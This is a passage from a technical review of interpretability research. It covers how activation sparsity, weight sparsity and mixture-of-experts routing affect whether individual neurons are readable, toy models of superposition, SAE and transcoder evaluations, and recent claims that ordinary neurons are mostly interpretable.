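| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

A typical description of a sparse neuron thus gets about 17 of 20 examples right, against 12 for the dense model with the same loss. Those two models predict text equally well, so worse prediction can't explain why the sparse neurons are easier to describe. Most of the gain comes from limiting how many neurons are active, rather than from having more of them. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to reach that loss, and a layer with 8,192 neurons may have enough to give each concept its own. But the width-matched model has just as many neurons with no limit on how many are active, and it scores only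 0.667. All 35 models share one random seed, so the experiment doesn't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

The test favours strong activations, because it samples active examples in proportion to their strength. Korznikov and colleagues also show text that activates 20 randomly chosen neurons at several strengths, and report a recognisable concept for every neuron. One responds to planning verbs such as "brainstorm" and "discuss", another to loud noises, and another to the moral at the end of a story. The weaker activations fit the concepts less well. For example, a neuron in the fourth layer is most active on the colon or dash that introduces a surprising object, as in "something they had never seen before:", but at a tenth of its peak it is active on ordinary words such as "that" and "in". The hard limit prevents the discarded neurons from carrying features, but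 a neuron among the top eight can still be weakly active for a reason other than its main concept.

### Circuits for single predictions

Korznikov and colleagues looked for circuits in the same model, using 16 prompts for which its probability for the expected next word was above 80%. They ranked neurons by their causal effect on that word and added them to the circuit until it reproduced at least 95% of the original probability with every other MLP neuron set to zero. They found such a circuit within the limit of 50 neurons for 15 of the 16 prompts, with a median size of 12 neurons and a range of 3 to 49.

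One prompt was "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", which the model continues with "eat". Its circuit has 11 neurons, and removing them cuts the probability of "eat" to a fifth. Some of the neurons respond to single words such as "for" and "something", one responds to a character's hunger, and later ones raise the probability of "eat". When the researchers set the hunger neuron to minus five times its original activation, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. This is evidence that the model uses the neuron as its label suggests, but ReLU never produces a negative activation, so the intervention puts the network in a state it could not reach by itself.

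For comparison, removing 11 random neurons left the probability of "eat" almost unchanged. This is a weak control if the 11 came from the whole model. At most 40 neurons are active on each token, so a ten-word prompt activates perhaps 400 of the model's 40,960 neurons, and a random choice would mostly remove inactive neurons. Removing 11 random active neurons would be a stronger control.

The circuits also differ in how much the model depends on them. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons are enough to reproduce the prediction "mirror", but removing them leaves the prediction with 90% of its probability. Other neurons must be able to support the same prediction, so the exclusivity claim fails for these three even if their labels are correct. The circuit sizes are not comparable to the 12 nodes of the weight-sparse string circuit, because these circuits include only MLP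 neurons, leave attention fully intact, and each apply to a single prompt.

### Making polysemantic neurons by compression

Because most neurons in the middle layer's sparse MLP were readable, Korznikov and colleagues could use it to watch polysemantic neurons form. They trained a dense MLP of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of the sparse MLP, which has 8,192, a method called distillation. The dense MLP's error was about 8% on a normalised scale.

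They then measured which neurons in the two networks are active together. For each teacher neuron, they averaged each student neuron's activation over the tokens where the teacher neuron was active, and scaled these averages to sum to one. About 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of the total. In the other direction, about 150 teacher neurons accounted for 80% of what a student neuron responds to. The second number largely follows from the first, because if each of the 8,192 teacher neurons is linked to 20 student neurons, each of the 1,024 student neurons must be linked to 160 teacher neurons on average.

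One student neuron combines four unrelated jobs. It responds to "own" and promotes names of body parts, to "they" and promotes verbs, to "together" and promotes "again" or "in", and to "upon" and promotes expressions of time. Its weights reflect such a mixture too. For each student neuron, the researchers averaged the weight vectors of its teacher neurons, giving more weight to the more important ones. The result had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the student's actual weights, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled pairing. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

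The figure of 150 calls for some caution because the method records which neurons are active on the same tokens. Two teacher neurons that often fire together will appear to share student neurons even if the student handles them separately. The same problem affects the result that teacher neurons which often occur together map to more similar sets of student neurons, since the measure itself produces some of that similarity.

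Still, the experiment shows that compressing many fairly readable neurons into fewer is enough to produce polysemantic ones, even when the features come from training on real text instead of from the experimenter. It can't show that polysemantic neurons arise this way in ordinary language models. The student's only task was to copy a layer that already had 8,192 sparse neurons. A dense model that learns from text has no such layer to copy, and might learn other features or fewer of them. One could test this by checking whether the neurons of the 1,024-neuron dense model from the table, which learned from the stories directly, mix the same features as the student's.

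### Whether SAEs and transcoders find the known neurons

Researchers can also use the sparse layer's known neurons to check tools that look for features in dense models. Korznikov and colleagues tested an SAE, which reconstructs the MLP's output from that same output, and a transcoder, which predicts the output from the MLP's input. Both had 8,192 features with 8 active at a time, as in the real layer. For each real neuron, they found the learned feature with the closest output direction and recorded the cosine similarity.

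The average cosine similarity between each neuron and its best match was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. Random directions would score roughly 0.24, because each neuron gets the best match out of 8,192 candidates. A cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so neither method came close to recovering the typical neuron. The transcoder also scored higher than the SAE with 4 or 16 active features and with two other versions of the sparsity rule.

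This is a poor result for SAEs, because the conditions suited them. The layer's output is a sum of a few fixed directions, and the researchers gave the SAE the right number of directions and the right number active, which nobody knows for an ordinary model. The SAE still reconstructed the output with an error below 4%, so a good reconstruction does not show that an SAE has found the parts the model computes with. The comparison assumes that the neurons are the true features. This is reasonable for a layer built this way, but using the result as evidence that neurons are the right units in dense models would be circular.

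### How few active neurons is best

The weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues benefited only from mild activation sparsity, whereas the TinyStories model gave good results with one neuron in a thousand active. The findings are compatible, partly because Gao's group measured how small a circuit could be at a given loss, while the description score depends only on whether a label predicts a neuron's activity. Gao's group also kept the total number of parameters constant while varying activation sparsity, so their models could not become wider to make up for fewer active units.

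The two kinds of sparsity also make different aspects of a model readable. A neuron's activity in the TinyStories model may be easy to describe even though its 512 connections to the residual stream are too many to go through by hand. But Gao and colleagues report that weight sparsity lets a model have more active units before they become polysemantic, which suggests that each kind of sparsity can partly substitute for the other.

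### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest language models already limit which neurons can be active to save computation. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router sends each token to a few of many smaller MLPs, called experts, and the neurons in the other experts contribute nothing. If activation sparsity makes neurons readable, these models should have more readable neurons than dense models.

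Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested a related idea in toy networks that compress 100 artificial features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Superposition decreased as the 20 dimensions were split among 4, 10 and then 20 experts. The dense network reconstructed the features somewhat better, though the gap narrowed with more experts. The paper calls the networks with more experts "more monosemantic", but uses the term to mean only that they have less superposition. Features can have separate directions and still each be spread over several neurons, so the result doesn't settle whether single neurons are interpretable.

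In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of only k neurons in each of 12 language models. Each probe had to detect one of 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, code and ordinary text. If a probe does well with k = 1, one neuron is enough to detect the concept. Single-neuron probes were often nearly perfect on the experts in mixture-of-experts models, but did much worse on dense models. The gap was smaller for Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts on each token, than for models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%.

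Total size does not seem to explain the difference. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses 1 billion of its about 7 billion parameters per token, did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses all 7 billion. But published models differ in more than their routing, and two features of the method favour mixtures of experts.

The method reports the best result over all layers for a dense model, but over all layers and all experts for a mixture, which gives the mixture many more chances at a high score. It also tests an expert only on tokens that the router sent there. A neuron can then look specific to a concept because the router has already removed most of the other text that would have activated it. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a first filter. This filtering can also leave an expert with far more examples of the concept than examples without it, which distorts their measure,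 F1. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected. If 95% of the tokens that reach an expert contain the concept, a probe that always predicts the concept has an F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.67 on a balanced set. Choosing the best expert would tend to favor these unbalanced sets. A fairer comparison would score each neuron on all tokens and count it as inactive whenever the router skips its expert.

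Even without these problems, the probes would show only that many concepts have a neuron that detects them well, which doesn't establish that most neurons respond to a single concept. Herbst and colleagues go on to label whole experts, such as one that closes brackets in LaTeX, though they don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic. With most of their labels, a language model could distinguish text that activated the expert from other text with an F1 above 0.8. However, *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) cites findings that experts often behave polysemantically and that routing matches human subject areas only weakly. An expert with several functions could still contain neurons with one function each, so this evidence bears more on the labels for experts than on single neurons.

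Some designs aim for readable units from the start. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) argues that layers should be both wide and sparsely activated, and adapts the mixture-of-experts layer for that purpose. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, goes further and makes every expert a single neuron. The router picks eight neurons from a large pool, and the layer computes

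output = Σ g_i (w_i^in · z) w_i^out

where z is the layer's input, g_i is the router's weight for neuron i, and w_i^in and w_i^out are the neuron's input and output weights. Several such pools work in parallel. The neurons have no activation function, and adding one made predictions worse.

With the same number of arithmetic operations, these models predicted text at least about as well as dense models and ordinary mixtures of experts. Very sparse activation therefore need not require anything close to the hundredfold or greater extra compute that weight sparsity does. The comparison could be less favourable in actual training time, because current chips run dense computation more efficiently.

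The evidence on meaning comes from a small four-layer model trained on TinyStories and concerns groups of neurons. Schug compared the router's choices on different tokens and found that similar words tend to activate similar groups. The group for one character's name resembles those for other names, and the group for "dog" resembles those for other animals. For "wore", even the closest matches were distant and had no apparent connection in meaning. Replacing the router's choices for one noun with those for another moderately shifted the model's prediction of the adjective that follows, so the groups affect its predictions. But one neuron can belong to many groups and need not mean the same thing in each.

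## The case that concepts are spread over many units

If one neuron can belong to many groups, a concept may correspond to a group of neurons rather than to any single neuron in it. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks can work this way because most concepts are absent from most text, so the directions that represent them can overlap with only occasional errors. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes an ordinary model as a noisy simulation of a much larger, sparser network, in which concepts would have the units of their own that they lack in the real one.

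### Five features in two dimensions

To find out whether training really produces such an arrangement, Elhage and colleagues used artificial data in which they knew the true features. An input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze x into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

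h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written W_i, is the direction that stands for feature i. The output for feature i is the dot product of W_i with h, plus a constant b_i, with negative results replaced by zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′.

Without the ReLU, the network does best by keeping the m most important features and dropping the rest. With the ReLU, it does the same as long as features are common. As they become rarer, it starts to represent more features than it has dimensions. With five equally important features in two dimensions, each present 5% of the time, the features' directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

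Call the features A to E, in order around the pentagon, and give each direction length 1. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart. If only A is present, with value 1, the dot products are

A: 1, B: 0.31, C: −0.81, D: −0.81, E: 0.31

The ReLU removes the negative values without changing A. A bias of −0.31 removes the interference at B and E, but it also cuts A to 0.69. Lengthening the directions can make up for this. At length 1.2, with a bias of −0.45, A comes back as 1 and the other four as 0. Training produced this kind of adjustment, with longer directions and a slight negative bias. However, the adjustment makes intermediate values come back too low. With these numbers, an A of 0.5 comes back as only 0.28.

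The errors are larger when two features are present together. If A and B are both present, both are recovered too strongly, at 1.45. If A and C are both present, their directions partly cancel, so neither is recovered, and B, which is absent but lies between them, appears at 0.45. But if each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are present together on only about 0.1% of inputs.

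An alternative to the pentagon gives two features a dimension each and always predicts the average for the other three. If features have the value 1 whenever they are present, the average squared errors per input for the two arrangements are as follows.

| Arrangement | Each feature present 1% of the time | Each feature present 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Two features stored, three dropped | 0.030 | 0.75 |
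| Five features in a pentagon | 0.0013 | 1.5 |

The pentagon is more than twenty times better for rare features and twice as bad for common ones. Many of the features a language model needs are very rare. Elhage and colleagues mention that language models contain information about people as obscure as some of the paper's authors, whose names probably make up less than one token in a million.

Large networks also have room for far more features than the two-dimensional example suggests. A 2,048-dimensional space has at most 2,048 mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, compared with 0.31 between neighbours in the pentagon. Interference still adds up when many features are active at once.

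In the two-dimensional example, a researcher who inspected one unit at a time would look at the two coordinates of h. The network works equally well at any rotation of the pentagon, so suppose A lies 10 degrees from the first axis.

| Feature present | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| C | −0.90 | 0.44 |
| D | −0.69 | −0.72 |
| E | 0.47 | −0.88 |

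Each coordinate responds to all five features. The first is strongly positive for A, moderately positive for E and negative for C and D, so no single label fits it. Yet the code is orderly, and anyone who knew the five directions could tell which feature was present. A network can therefore have a simple structure even when its single units can't be labeled.

### Superposition among neurons

The coordinates of h are not neurons in the strict sense, because no nonlinear function acts on them separately. To test real neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with a ReLU in the hidden layer to output the absolute value of each feature. Two neurons can do this exactly for one feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Without sharing, 40 neurons could handle 20 features, but the researchers gave them 100.

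When features were common, each neuron responded to a single feature. When they were rare enough, neurons responded to several, and the network computed approximate absolute values for more features than it could handle separately. At intermediate levels of rarity, the same network contained both kinds of neuron. Many of the mixed neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its main feature, while its weaker ones come from a mixture of features. Researchers had seen the same pattern in language models.

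Some neurons in these networks can be understood only together. In one arrangement, a neuron reads feature A with a weight of 2 and feature B with a weight of −½, then writes to A's output with a weight of ½ and to B's with a weight of 2. When B is −1, the neuron's activation is ½, which adds the correct 1 to B's output and an error of only ¼ to A's. When A is 1, the activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to A's output but an error of 4 to B's. Another neuron responds to A and pushes B's output far below zero, and the final ReLU then sets it to zero. Someone who studied that second neuron alone might reasonably label it "A", although it serves to keep A from producing a false output for B.

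*Compressed Computation* (2025) examines a small toy network that computes the logical AND of pairs of inputs. For any given pair, the neurons fall into four classes according to how they respond to the two inputs, and a weighted sum of the classes approximates the AND. The circuit uses all the neurons for every pair, so no neuron stands for any one AND.

These experiments show that gradient descent can find superposition and that a network can compute with it, but not how much real models use it. The experimenters chose the features and made them rare and, in most cases, independent, whereas nobody has a list of the true features of English. Elhage and colleagues expect real networks to have superposition and polysemantic neurons too, but they are much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes. In the distillation experiment on children's stories, compressing a layer of fairly readable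 neurons produced polysemantic ones. This supports the theory with features learned from text, though the researchers still arranged the setting.

### The car and the dogs

The idea came into circuit research from image models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a paper from OpenAI, examines individual neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Most of the neurons it describes have a clear meaning, such as a curve at a particular angle, but one, numbered 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The researchers generated images that excite this neuron as strongly as possible, and found whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts in them. They concluded that the neuron was not responding to something that cats and cars share.

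Neurons with several meanings make circuits harder to trace. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relationships.

*Zoom In* also describes a circuit that seemed to show how these mixed neurons arise. In one of the later middle layers, a neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no equally pure car detector. Instead, the car neuron connects to several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Because the network had already detected cars separately before mixing them with dogs, Olah and colleagues inferred that it was saving neurons rather than failing to tell the two apart. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same image, a later layer can determine which is present.

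If that explanation is right, a later neuron should recover the car signal from the particular combination of dog neurons that carries it, perhaps along with evidence that there is no fur. In October 2026 Cammarata, who co-wrote the original work, reported in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that "nothing reads that combination". He adds that he knows of no second published circuit of the same kind. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and his essay argues more broadly that most ordinary neurons are readable.

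In *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a news report on the essay, 高 (2026) writes that Cammarata's team traced and ablated the circuit and concluded that the dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. The car and dog signals both pass through these neurons on their way to the parts that classify each. The neurons looked like dog detectors because ImageNet, the training set, has many more dogs than cars, which drew the generated images towards dogs.

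If this is right, the field's best-known example of superposition was a group of neurons with a single, unfamiliar meaning. The objection is good because it tests whether the network uses the pattern of activity, and a pattern stores a concept for the network only if something later in the network depends on it. The absence of a second example is weaker evidence because, by Cammarata's own account, researchers largely stopped studying native circuits and turned to decompositions such as SAEs, so few people were looking for one.

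*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) adds to the evidence from the car circuit. It reports that SAEs can split some of InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons into features that are closer to monosemantic, as superposition predicts. But an SAE with many features could also divide one broad concept into several narrow ones, so a successful split does not show that the neuron represented unrelated concepts.

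A more direct test would be to give a network fewer neurons and see whether it mixes unrelated features. 高 describes an experiment in which Cammarata cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. All ten neurons were interpretable, but they covered broader categories, such as curves at any angle. This counts against the idea that networks mix unrelated features whenever they have too few neurons. It is weaker evidence about rare features, because curves are common in images, and the toy model does not predict superposition for common features either.

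### Ratings and probes in language models

Language models seemed to offer even stronger evidence, since few of their neurons made sense to anyone. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had people score neurons in their one-layer model. Cammarata reports that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI that year used a language model to write the explanations. By its most generous measure, the project could explain about 1.7% of neurons.

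Low scores of this kind show that a method failed to describe the neurons. Superposition could be the reason, but the rater may also have seen too few examples or a mixture of strong and weak activations, or the concept may have been hard to put into words. Bricken's model also had only 512 neurons in its single MLP layer. The theory predicts the most sharing in small layers, so the median of 0 may not apply to models with thousands of neurons in each of many layers.

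Sparse probing, the method that Herbst and colleagues used on mixture-of-experts models, comes closer to testing the theory, because it can show that a concept is present in a group of neurons even when no single neuron in the group detects it well. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to language models in 2023 and found that some concepts had their own neuron, while others became clear only when the probe combined several polysemantic neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists this work among the reasons researchers turned away from neurons.

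Several neurons together can detect a concept that none of them detects well alone. Suppose one neuron fires for concepts A and B, another for A and C, and a third for A and D. Each is a poor detector of A because it also fires for another concept. But all three fire together only when A is present or, rarely, when B, C and D coincide. A probe that adds the three activations and applies a high threshold therefore detects A almost perfectly.

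If such a probe succeeds, the information is present in the neurons, but the model may not use it. Cammarata found the same gap in the car circuit. A probe can draw on any combination of neurons that helps with its task, including combinations that no later layer uses.

More recent measurements confirm that predictions depend on many neurons at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models by keeping only the most active neurons on each token and counting how many each model needed for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Superposition would explain these results, but so would a text with many concepts present at once, each represented by one neuron.

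Spreading a concept over many neurons also need not make the neurons uninterpretable. Shone and Dunlap, both of Anthropic, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. That would violate exclusivity, the claim that no other unit carries the concept, while leaving each neuron with a sensible label. The title question therefore has two parts that can have different answers: whether a concept is carried by only one unit, and whether each unit stands for a single concept.

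### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

A neuron can respond to unrelated features even when the network has enough dimensions to represent each one separately. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. First, the features' directions may not line up with individual neurons. For example, if a network has two neurons and two features, one feature might activate the neurons in the proportions (1, 1) and the other in the proportions (1, −1). Both neurons then respond to both features, but the two directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other. Second, a feature may have a nonlinear code, which no single direction can capture. Third, the network may combine parts without having separate features at all.

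Lecomte describes how polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident during training. Before training, the weights are random, so each feature happens to be slightly more strongly connected to some neurons than to others. If training rewards concentrated codes, the strongest connection grows while the others shrink, until a single neuron represents the feature. Two features can end up on the same neuron, making it polysemantic. In experiments with L1 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of absolute weights or activations, every weight ended at 0 or close to 1 or −1.

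This is the arithmetic of shared birthdays. If n features each settle on one of m neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is

n(n − 1) / 2m

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features would share a neuron by chance, even though there are ten neurons for every feature. Some of these pairs would still share a neuron after training. If one feature has a weight of 1 and the other a weight of −1, the interference between them is negative and a ReLU can remove it, so separating them would barely reduce the loss as long as they rarely occur together.

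Lecomte presents this accidental account as compatible with superposition, and both could operate in the same model, but they imply different remedies. In the toy models of superposition, mixed neurons need not form if there are enough neurons for every feature. Under the accidental account, extra neurons help only gradually. With 100 features, it would take about 5,000 neurons to reduce the expected number of feature pairs sharing a neuron to one. Changing how training starts, or what it penalises, might work better than adding neurons.

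### Interference weights

Even if researchers find the right directions, they still have to work out how the features connect, and superposition complicates that too. In the pentagon, the weight from feature A to the output for its neighbour B is the dot product of their directions, which is 0.45 when the directions have length 1.2. This weight exists because the two directions overlap, not because the task links A to B, and the bias has to cancel its effect.

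In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) treat a toy network as a small circuit that should connect each feature only to itself. They call the unwanted connections between different features interference weights. They trained two copies of a version with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each from a different random starting point. The connections from each feature to itself were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

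Real and interference weights overlap heavily in size in a more realistic version, in which 128 features share 16 dimensions and the intended connections are themselves random, so ignoring the small weights does not separate the two kinds. Olah and colleagues therefore consider two definitions. One compares each weight with the weight that an ideal network without superposition would have, and the other depends on whether removing the weight makes the loss worse. Both take too much computation to apply to every pair of features in a large model.

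Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) have since found an example that fits the loss-based definition in a trained language model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, they trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model can finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". Part of that prediction comes from a direct path that runs from the embedding of "IN", through the residual stream, to the scores of possible next tokens. The largest weight on this path favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse.

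The model gets the word right because this weight has little effect. "E" is the one continuation that the direct path, the attention block and the MLP all score fairly highly, and together they outweigh the odd favourites of each. Turner and colleagues measure a weight's effectiveness as

½ · E[Var_p(a)]

where a lists the amounts that the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, p gives the model's probabilities for those tokens, and E is an average over text. Raising the score of a token that stays very improbable hardly changes this variance. For "utions" the result is about a thousand times smaller than for the most effective weights from "IN". Ranked by effectiveness instead of size, "E" rises to second place, behind "T".

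This example avoids the common objection that an SAE may have created the pattern it found, because the direct path starts and ends with tokens and involves no learned features. The overlap is unavoidable because the vocabulary has 4,096 tokens and the residual stream has only 256 channels. But this overlap is in the residual stream, so it doesn't show that the model's neurons hold unrelated concepts.

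Turner and colleagues then tried to recover the larger, sparser network that the model supposedly simulates. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out every connection among tokens, positions, features and outputs, which gave about 331 million weights. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the original model's parameter count. Keeping only 1%, which roughly matches that count, badly damaged performance.

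A better method of choosing weights would not help much, because about half of the weights in a random sample improved predictions on average. This is a problem for the strong form of the hypothesis, under which removing the interference should reveal a sparse circuit. Turner and colleagues suspect that they described the model using the wrong features, and note that several of the transcoder's features are polysemantic. They may be right, but the sparse network remains a conjecture until someone finds features that reveal it.

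### What superposition predicts for sparse models

The theory allows for networks without polysemantic units. Elhage and colleagues found sharp transitions between networks with superposition and networks without it, and could remove it from their toy models by penalising hidden activations, though this raised the loss. They also argued that superposition is useful because a network normally uses computation for every neuron, active or not. If only active neurons used computation, one could split a polysemantic neuron into several dedicated ones without using more. Given this argument, one would expect the readable neurons found in models that allow only a few neurons to be active.

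Weight-sparse models have few connections, and each additional channel that carries a feature uses more of them. Superposition over large groups of channels therefore takes a large share of the available connections, but a model that is short of channels could still gain from superposition over two or three.

That would fit the concepts that Gao and colleagues found spread over several nodes in their models. Their method of simplifying circuits could also hide more such cases. In the bracket-counting circuit, they merged several nodes that seemed redundant into one. They warn that merging nodes can conceal superposition, though they think it did not do so there.

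Two features can share a channel without extra weights if one makes it positive and the other makes it negative. A neuron that reads the channel with a positive weight then responds to the first feature, and its nonlinearity suppresses the second. This arrangement worked so well in the toy models that training produced it under a wide range of conditions. Weight-sparse models should therefore contain channels whose positive and negative values have different meanings. Some will pair natural opposites, such as double and single quotes, but superposition predicts that others will pair unrelated concepts that rarely occur together.

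The OpenAI models also avoid some of the pressure that Turner's model was under. Most have 2,048 residual channels for 2,048 tokens, and their dense table of token pairs directly handles the kind of prediction that produced "utions", so less of the residual stream has to carry that information. If their units are easier to read than an ordinary model's, this reduced pressure may be part of the reason, along with the scarcity of connections.

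When units in sparse models still combine concepts, which concepts they combine could help to decide between the explanations. Superposition favours concepts that seldom occur together, and in the toy models the statistics of the data strongly influenced which features shared space. Accidental sharing depends on the random starting weights, so the pairs should change between training runs. Cammarata expects the concepts to be related, because a neuron's meaning develops from an earlier one. Training the same weight-sparse model from several random starting points and comparing the pairs would distinguish these possibilities, but only for concepts researchers can identify in every run.

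## The case that ordinary neurons are already mostly readable

Cammarata expects mixed neurons to combine related concepts, a view that is part of a wider reassessment of ordinary models' neurons in 2026. Several groups now argue that researchers misjudged these neurons because early studies used small or awkwardly designed networks and weak tools, and sometimes measured the wrong quantities. If they are right, people can already read most neurons in existing models, and sparse training would need another justification.

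### Neurons with two poles

Most of this work concerns Llama and Qwen models, whose neurons have two sets of input weights instead of one. The activation is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the layer's input and g and u are the two sets of weights. SiLU(z) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is very negative. The first factor, called the gate, therefore mostly determines whether the neuron is active, and the second determines its sign. If g · x is 4, the activation is about 11.8 when u · x is 3 and about −11.8 when u · x is −3. If g · x is −4, the same two inputs give only about −0.2 and 0.2.

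The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is its fixed vector of output weights. Positive and negative activations therefore push the stream in opposite directions. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and often describe them separately.

Counting poles separately makes neurons look cleaner, because a neuron with two unrelated concepts, one at each pole, would count as two clean poles. Superposition predicts that unrelated concepts will share neurons in this way, so a high percentage of clean poles is weaker evidence against superposition than the same percentage of clean neurons would be.

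### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked whether circuits made of neurons are larger than circuits made of SAE features. They argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the MLP's output, a vector in the residual stream, instead of the neurons' activations.

Their main test uses Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, and asks it to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". There are four sentence patterns, each with 300 pairs of prompts for finding a circuit and 40 for testing it. If m is the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one, then

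faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m_full is the value of m in the intact model, m_circuit is its value when everything outside the circuit is mean-ablated, and m_none is its value when everything is ablated. A second measure, completeness, replaces m_circuit with the value of m when only the circuit is ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the measure's name, a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 4 in the full model and 0 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.8 and ablating only the circuit gives 0.2, its faithfulness is 0.95 and its completeness is 0.05.

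Ablating every neuron in turn would take too long, so Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's effect as

(activation on the prompt − activation on the paired prompt) × slope

where the slope measures how m responds to a small change in the neuron. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points between the two activations. A newer one, RelP, computes it once, after freezing some of the model's nonlinear parts at their current values. The frozen parts include the attention weights and the curved factor in SiLU. The approximation only affects the ranking, because the final tests run the original model.

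Switching from MLP outputs to neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE feature circuits, but RelP closed that gap. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This total counts the same neuron at two tokens twice, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. The advantage also held when the researchers found circuits without paired prompts, which matters for behaviours that have no obvious counterpart to compare with.

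Transcoders, like SAEs, are a rival to ordinary neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that transcoder circuits are more compact than neuron circuits that replace the model equally well. It suggests this may be because a transcoder feature merges several neurons that fire together into one more meaningful unit. But its title also describes many transcoder features as "Neurons in Disguise", so the paper gives some support to both sides.

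A circuit can also be small without its parts being readable. The forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* reports that small sets of neurons in a dense model strongly control its output, but that their roles are often generic, such as selecting an answer or suppressing common words.

Arora and colleagues therefore looked at what the neurons in a circuit represent, using the prompt "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method found 257 neurons that contributed to the answer, Austin. They hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". They tested each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance,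 made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the states group had no such effect.

In most of 50 questions of this kind, changing one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. This is good evidence for the third claim about units and concepts, that the model uses the neuron as a signal of the concept, but weaker evidence about neurons in general. The researchers chose the 23 neurons for their descriptions, and they make up only 9% of the 257 in the circuit, so the example can't show what share of the circuit is readable. Some labels also fit the groups only loosely. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron has the description "words ending in 'un'". Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

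### One main job

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a dense model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand about 2–4%. He reports similar results for mixture-of-experts models and for models with up to trillions of parameters.

These figures describe individual poles, and each neuron has two. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and most of those would have two jobs in all. The figures also allow for offshoots, which become more common at weaker activations. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the share depends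 on the threshold and on what counts as a single thing. He gives the number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

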